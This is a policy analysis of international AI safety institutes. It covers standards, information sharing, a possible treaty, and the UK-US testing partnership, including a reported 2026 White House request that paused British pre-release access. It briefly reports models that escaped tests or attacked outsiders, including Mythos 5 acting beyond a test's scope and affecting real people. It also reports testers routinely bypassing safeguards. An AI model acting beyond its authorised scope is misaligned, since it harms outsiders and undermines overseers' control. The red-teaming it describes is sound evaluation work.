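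### Agreeing on more than method

Much as Verdier would predict, the members' institutional forms make it hard for them to go much further. Singapore's university institute can endorse a better way to grade answers without requiring a minister to act. But if the members jointly declared a model too dangerous, the EU AI Office might have to act against the model's developer, while the American centre has a duty to resist burdensome foreign regulation. The British institute would be telling its ministers that they needed a power they lack.

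An agreement on method can still acquire legal force. The EU's code of practice requires evaluations of the most advanced models to be valid and reproducible, and a developer could cite the Network's guide as evidence that its tests met this requirement. Other governments could refer to the guide in their laws, as they often do with technical standards.

Institutes could also take their methods to the formal standards bodies. The most established for AI is a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Its members are national delegations with equal votes, including those of China and India. Fort (2024) argues in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* that institutes would bring technical skill and a public-interest perspective to a process that industry usually leads.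 But the committee is slow. ISO and the IEC normally revise standards every five years and charge for most of them.

Fort compares three groups that could write safety standards. The countries that signed the Seoul statement would be quick and expert, but the rest of the world might not accept what they wrote. The ISO and IEC committee has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. A group built around the US and China would fall between them, and Fort suggests it could work on incident response plans. The Network could draft testing methods, and the ISO and IEC committee could turn the ones that last into standards. Other countries may be wary of this arrangement while the American centre's official jobs include securing US dominance of such standards.

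### What institutes may tell each other

*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) is the most useful guide to information sharing between institutes. For each kind of information, Thurnherr asks whether it belongs to a company and whether a leak would help someone build or misuse a more capable model. The answers for the four main kinds follow.

| Information | Benefit of sharing | Danger | Thurnherr's advice |
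|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Institutes avoid duplicating work and can compare results | Detailed techniques for drawing out a dangerous ability could help an attacker | Share standards and software freely, and detailed methods case by case |
| Results | Governments get the same picture of what a model can do | The developer may stop cooperating, and rivals may learn what to work on | Decide case by case after release, and do not share with the whole Network before it |
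| Model details and access | Other institutes can run their own tests | Spies or criminals could steal the model or its design | Do not share with the Network |
| Incidents | Other countries can prepare for similar problems | A detailed report may reveal a weakness that still exists | Share definitions, but not detailed reports of cyber-attacks on developers |

Thurnherr would still let an institute share some of the most sensitive information with one trusted ally. Britain and Canada have taken this approach through intelligence channels.

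This caution is sensible for model details, but Thurnherr would also keep test results from the Network before release, when a foreign government most needs a warning. However, if results were shared with all ten members, a developer would have to trust ten sets of officials, and a single leak could end its cooperation with all of them.

The advice on incidents needs updating because Thurnherr was mainly concerned with attacks on AI companies, whereas the most serious incidents of 2026 involved models that escaped from tests or attacked outsiders. A short notice could cover the model's name, what it did and whether anyone had contained it. This would reveal little about how the model works, and a foreign cyber-security agency could act on it the same day.

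Sharing methods risks creating what Thurnherr calls a research "monoculture". If every institute uses the same test, they will all miss the same problems. The members therefore need enough common practice to compare results, while still checking findings in different ways.

On the open question of what to share, Canada's institute favours openness about a test's purpose and method, according to UK AISI, but would withhold successful jailbreaks and data on chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber risks. Members can sometimes share such material privately. For example, in the February 2025 test, the UK ran 13,000 prompts from an internal French hacking benchmark.

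The law also makes it harder to share a company's secrets. The EU seems to be the only member with an information gateway written for AI, and that gateway doesn't cover most of its partners in the Network. The British and American bodies have no statute of their own and so no gateway designed for test results, but their staff do have duties of secrecy. An American federal employee who discloses a company's trade secrets without legal authority commits a crime, and British officials owe duties of confidence.

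The position is less clear for the French, Japanese and Singaporean institutes, which rely on the secrecy rules of their members or hosts. South Korea has given its institute a legal basis, but that does not by itself permit the institute to share confidential information. The Network has published no common secrecy rule to fill these gaps, though it could borrow IOSCO's.

### What a treaty would need from the institutes

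Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027, and Andy Burnham wants to put AI at its centre. The G20 relies on consensus and cannot make law. The House of Commons business committee has also called for an international convention on AI, which could bind the countries that ratified it.

The G20 has the advantage of including China and India, along with eight of the Network's ten members (all except Singapore and Kenya). Britain's time as G20 chair in 2009 offers a useful precedent. Leaders meeting in London that year set up the Financial Stability Board, which brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators to monitor risks and reforms. The board has a secretariat, but its decisions are not legally binding. A similar board for AI could give the institutes permanent staff and bring in countries outside the Network without waiting for a treaty.

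A convention would need institutes to do more than the Network does now. If countries agreed not to release a model above a certain level of danger, someone would have to define the test, run it on unreleased models and tell the other parties the result. The institutes can help define the test, but most cannot demand access to a model, and many could not share their findings without the developer's consent. They also have no agreed way to test agents, which are likely to be among the systems a convention would most need to cover.

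Governments could write these missing powers into the convention. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each country to name a national authority to deal with the other parties. An AI convention could also require this authority to have the legal power to examine models and share its findings. Britain would then have to pass a law before ratifying, which might finally settle whether AISI or another body should be able to demand access. The United States would be harder to bring in, because two-thirds of the Senate would have to approve a treaty and the present administration opposes foreign limits on American companies.

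Even with those powers, the American and Chinese governments would not simply accept each other's test results. The FDA took almost five years to assess Europe's medicines inspectors, even though those governments were allies. But Chinese companies publish capable open-weight models, and the American centre and Japan's institute have already tested one of them, GLM-5.3. A Chinese laboratory could run the same test and exchange code and transcripts with them, as the American, British and Singaporean teams did when they tested Llama. Each side would learn how good the other's testers are without having to reveal any secrets.

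## Britain's access to American models: the agreement of 2024 and the dispute of 2026

The Network's British and American members have worked together more closely than any other pair. They tested models before release under a bilateral agreement that is older than the Network. The Network's joint tests used models that were already public. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked two American developers to withhold new models from the British institute until US agencies had reviewed them, and it reportedly reversed the request 17 days later.

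### What the two governments signed

The US Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, signed a memorandum of understanding on 1 April 2024. It took effect immediately, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*. The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) summarises what the two institutes intended to do:

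- develop a shared approach to evaluating models, including methods and infrastructure
- run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model
- carry out technical research together
- explore exchanges of staff
- share information across all their work, within the limits of national law and of contracts

Governments use words like "intend" when they do not want to create a legal obligation. The government would have had to present a treaty to Parliament before ratifying it, but Donelan signed the memorandum and told MPs about it two weeks later, in a statement recorded in UK Parliament's *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024).

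It is unclear whether the agreement covered access to models. The official summary does not mention it, but the summary gives only the "key elements", so the full text may go further. UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*, a one-sentence notice, lists "share model access" among the things agreed. Either way, neither institute had advanced models of its own to share, only what developers had given it, and the reference to contracts meant that the developers' terms still applied.

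### The joint tests of Claude and o1

The cooperation began in mid-2024. According to Anthropic's model card, which the forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* quotes, the UK institute tested a near-final version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and shared its results with the US institute. The post's author suspected that the British testers had only shallow access.

Later that year, the institutes jointly tested two models before release, first an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1. They had originally planned only a single test of a public model. Each institute ran its own tests, and the companies received the findings before release. The scores below come from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. Brackets show the best older model's score on the same test.

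| Test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 22 October 2024 | o1, released 5 December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public hacking challenges | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
| UK: beginner-level hacking challenges | 36% (29%) | 36% (46%) |
| US: improving another AI model | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |
| UK: software engineering | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |

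The two institutes got opposite results for both models when they tested hacking ability. In the American test, Claude was slightly worse than the best older model and o1 was better. In the British test, Claude was better and o1 was worse. Some of these gaps may be noise, as NIST warned, since a few tasks either way would change the percentages. But a government that had seen only one set of results could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about either model, which is a good reason for two institutes to test separately and then compare results.

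Both institutes also found that they could routinely get round the version of Claude's safeguards they tested. The US institute found that biology tools improved both models' performance on research questions, and that Claude with these tools sometimes beat human experts. The UK institute chose not to publish its biology findings.

All these models are now obsolete, but the tests still show that, less than a year after their memorandum, two government units could arrange access to the same unreleased model and agree on what to publish.

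### What lasted after the change of president

The testing continued after Trump returned to office. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that both bodies looked for weaknesses in its defences against jailbreaks before it released models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI gave the British institute prototypes of its safeguards, models with their guardrails removed and internal policy guidance for tests of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* notes that the UK institute was still presenting such work as a UK–US partnership in September 2025.

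However, Anthropic describes the tests as part of its "respective agreements" with the two bodies, so the British institute could have kept its access to Claude even if the 2024 memorandum had lapsed. That the working relationship lasted is therefore little evidence of how strong the memorandum was. Neither government seems to have announced an end to the memorandum, although both institutes have changed their names since signing it.

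It also produced useful results well into 2026. In April the British institute published a test of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the first model to complete the institute's simulated 32-step attack on a network. The model succeeded in three of ten attempts.

### A refused exemption in June 2026

On 12 June the Commerce Department blocked foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, an early warning to Britain that Washington could interrupt its access to American models. The government of Keir Starmer, then prime minister, spent the weekend asking for an exemption. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that the answer was "zero chance". American officials indicated they were more likely to lift the restrictions for everyone, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*.

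They did so on 30 June, but at first only for Fable 5. Anthropic could restore Mythos 5 only to American organisations that the federal government had approved, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach "volatile".

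The British institute was nevertheless testing Mythos 5 in July, so a restriction on customers did not necessarily exclude government testers, which made the events of September more surprising.

### September and October 2026, day by day

- 1 September: Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, to a set of American organisations. It said it was working with the US government to expand access to other partners at home and abroad, according to Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*.
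- 3 September: OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which the British institute had tested beforehand.
- 9 September: News sites were relaying a Financial Times report that the institute had not received Mythos 5.1 before its release, although comparable American bodies had. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* describes this as a first for a major model. The Cabinet Office replied that the institute still worked closely with companies, "including Anthropic", and pointed to its test of Astra.
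- 22 September: Trump and Burnham met at the United Nations in New York. On the same day, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.
- 24 September: Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to hold new models back from the institute until the US had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*.
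- 25 September: A British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment.
- 11 October: The Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, relays its account that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied behind the scenes and that the institute had regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.
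- 12 October: The Cabinet Office confirmed that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models.

The 17 days are the time between two newspaper reports. Nobody has published the date of the White House's request. Butcher writes that the request prompted Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1, in which case the White House must have made it by the start of September. Anthropic might instead have withheld the model on its own initiative, or because of the general rules on who could have it. In either case, if the institute got Mythos 5.1 only in October, it went without the model for much longer than 17 days.

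It is also uncertain which other models the request affected. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) connects the request to the three models launched on 22 September and counts Opus 5.5 as the second model within a month that Anthropic had declined to submit. OpenAI's response is less clear. Politico's report named only OpenAI and Anthropic, so Google DeepMind's appearance in the account of the reversal is unexplained.

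### What officials confirmed

Anthropic said publicly that Mythos 5.1 was available only to American organisations. Henry de Zoete, a director of the institute, acknowledged that it did not have access to the model. The Cabinet Office put its name to the test of Astra and, in October, to the renewed testing.

Unnamed sources supplied nearly everything else. Politico relied on a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Bloomberg's source, a British official, was also anonymous, but this confirmation is valuable because it came from the other government. The account of Narayan's lobbying has weaker support, and the government had an obvious interest in people believing it. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment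 on the reversal, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

There is therefore good evidence that the White House made a request and that British testing later resumed. The White House's reasons for making the request and then dropping it are much less certain.

### Would legal power have secured the models?

The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex argued at the time that an institute relying on companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth", and that governments should make independent testing compulsory. This reliance on voluntary access explains why Britain had no formal response.

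A British regulator with a right of access would have changed the companies' position most if Washington only made a request. The companies could have told the White House that British law required them to cooperate. The London accountants Goodman Jones similarly wanted an order before handing over their clients' papers. That argument might have worked for Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Sol if the companies wanted to sell those models in Britain.

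It would have been far less useful for Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was not offering to British customers. Aviation authorities can insist on their own checks because an airline needs permission to use their airspace, but a model that stays in the United States needs no such permission. The EU's experience suggests the same. It had been able to enforce its AI Act since August, yet its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had access only to the older Mythos 5. The comparison is imperfect because ENISA does not enforce the Act and the newer model was not on general sale in Europe.

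The White House could also have turned its request into an export-control order, as the Commerce Department had done in June. An American company that could not obey both governments would almost certainly have obeyed its own and withdrawn the model from Britain. A statutory regulator would have made the request harder to carry out but could not have guaranteed access.

### Would a binding agreement have helped?

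The 2024 memorandum was not binding and gave Britain no legal claim against the United States. But a treaty with the same wording would also have left the White House free to make the same request, because the published terms contain no promise that either government would let developers share unreleased models.

A better agreement could have covered access directly and required notice before either side interrupted it. With a 30-day notice period like the one in the IOSCO memorandum, the British testers could have worked throughout the reported 17 days, and the White House would have changed its mind before the notice period ended.

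This would still have depended on the administration following the rule. The administration would probably have demanded an exception for national security, and the models that most interest British testers are the most likely to fall under it. A treaty would have made a breach more embarrassing and given Burnham a clearer complaint to raise in New York, but it would have needed the Senate's approval. A memorandum with a notice period would have been easier to get and might have been enough for a dispute this short.

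### American companies and American security

The senior official gave Politico a reason for putting US agencies first: "Because they're American companies". The developers' location best explains why Washington can interrupt British testing. Anthropic and OpenAI need good relations with the government that regulates their exports and buys their products, so after the export controls in June, the White House did not need to make a threat in September.

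Changing the British institute's form could not have persuaded the companies. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, called any British strategy that relied on the institute beyond the next two years "unserious". That seems too strong, since the institute can also test open models and do research that does not depend on American companies. But McBride was right that the problem went beyond one model.

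The official said the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners, so location alone does not explain why Washington wanted to intervene. A government that learns of a new hacking ability first can fix its own systems before anyone else, even an ally, learns of it. The official also said "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". That fits Trump's June order, under which the government was expected to preview a model before any other "trusted partner" received it, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*.

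If the companies had to wait only until US agencies finished their reviews, British access might have returned partly because those reviews were done. This is compatible with the Telegraph's description of the reversal as a change of decision, and a minister's lobbying could also have sped it up.

The security argument has weaknesses. Only weeks earlier, the British institute had tested Astra before its release, although OpenAI rated that model's hacking ability as "critical". American agencies may have reviewed Astra first, or the White House may have applied its policy inconsistently. If officials feared theft, excluding one allied tester would have done little to prevent it. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's former chief scientist, told The Guardian that the developers themselves could not stop a hostile state from stealing their models.

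A stronger security argument against the institute came from its own tests, though no official is known to have made it. During the institute's July tests, Mythos 5 took actions beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*. The institute has since stopped giving models internet access by default in its cyber tests. An American official could reasonably have asked for better precautions before sending the institute a more capable model.

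Politics may have mattered too. The Russian newspaper Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026) reports that Trump had said "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models. Burnham was calling for common international standards. The lawyer Preston Byrne blamed Britain's regulation of online speech, but there is little evidence that this influenced the decision. The senior official gave Politico two reasons for the request, the companies' nationality and the security of American systems. The security reason is plausible but may not be the whole explanation.

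An arm's-length institute would probably have done no better. It might have looked less like an agency of a foreign government, but a rule that favoured American organisations would have disadvantaged a British university as much as a British ministry. According to Ruberry, on 9 September Anthropic promised "wide-ranging access" to the institute that had investigated OpenAI's security incidents. This was evidently METR, an American nonprofit. METR's independence may have appealed to Anthropic, but being American was also an advantage.

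Distance from ministers could even have prolonged the dispute. If Narayan's lobbying helped, it was because a minister could speak for the British government and treat access as a matter between allies. The head of a university institute would have had to ask a minister to do this, and the minister might have had more urgent business.

### Whether the quick repair shows resilience

The dispute can also be read the opposite way, as evidence that informal ties worked well. Neither government needed a court, a new law or a treaty committee to restore access. By contrast, the British courts took six months to settle one American request for accountancy papers. The institute and Anthropic also continued to work together. On 23 October they simultaneously published separate reports on the July incident, though both had reason to find the subject awkward.

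The technical relationship looks resilient. Staff at the two companies and the institute had worked together for years and wanted to continue, so testing could resume as soon as the White House allowed it. A treaty between governments without such working relationships might have produced formal meetings and very little testing.

The political permission looks much less secure. In June, Britain asked for an exemption and did not get one. In October it got what it wanted, but Washington still made the decision. A 17-day interruption is also long in AI testing. Developers launched three models two days before Politico's report. The institute could still examine those models later, but it was too late for pre-release tests, which are more useful to a developer deciding whether to launch.

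Cavanaugh and Camilleri fairly conclude that the institute can no longer take privileged access for granted. The quick repair shows that both sides valued the testing, but a company choosing between a British request and an American one now knows that the American government is more likely to make trouble for it.

### The terms of the restored access

Neither government appears to have published a written agreement restoring access. The Straits Times, carrying a Reuters summary of the Telegraph's report, describes the change as permission for developers to give the British government early access without getting into trouble with the administration. This permission does not oblige them to do so or prevent the White House from asking them to stop again.

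In a similarly brief statement on 12 October, the Cabinet Office confirmed that testing was under way after work with the US government. It did not say whether American agencies must still finish their own reviews first, how much time the British testers would get, whether they would see models with their safeguards off, or what they could tell other countries. There may be a private exchange of letters that answers these questions.

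Britain published terms with another ally that week, when it renewed its AI security partnership with Canada. A similar document with the United States could have said that American agencies would see a model first and that developers could share it with Britain after a fixed number of days. This would have accommodated the administration's stated security concern, and the institute would have known when it could start work.
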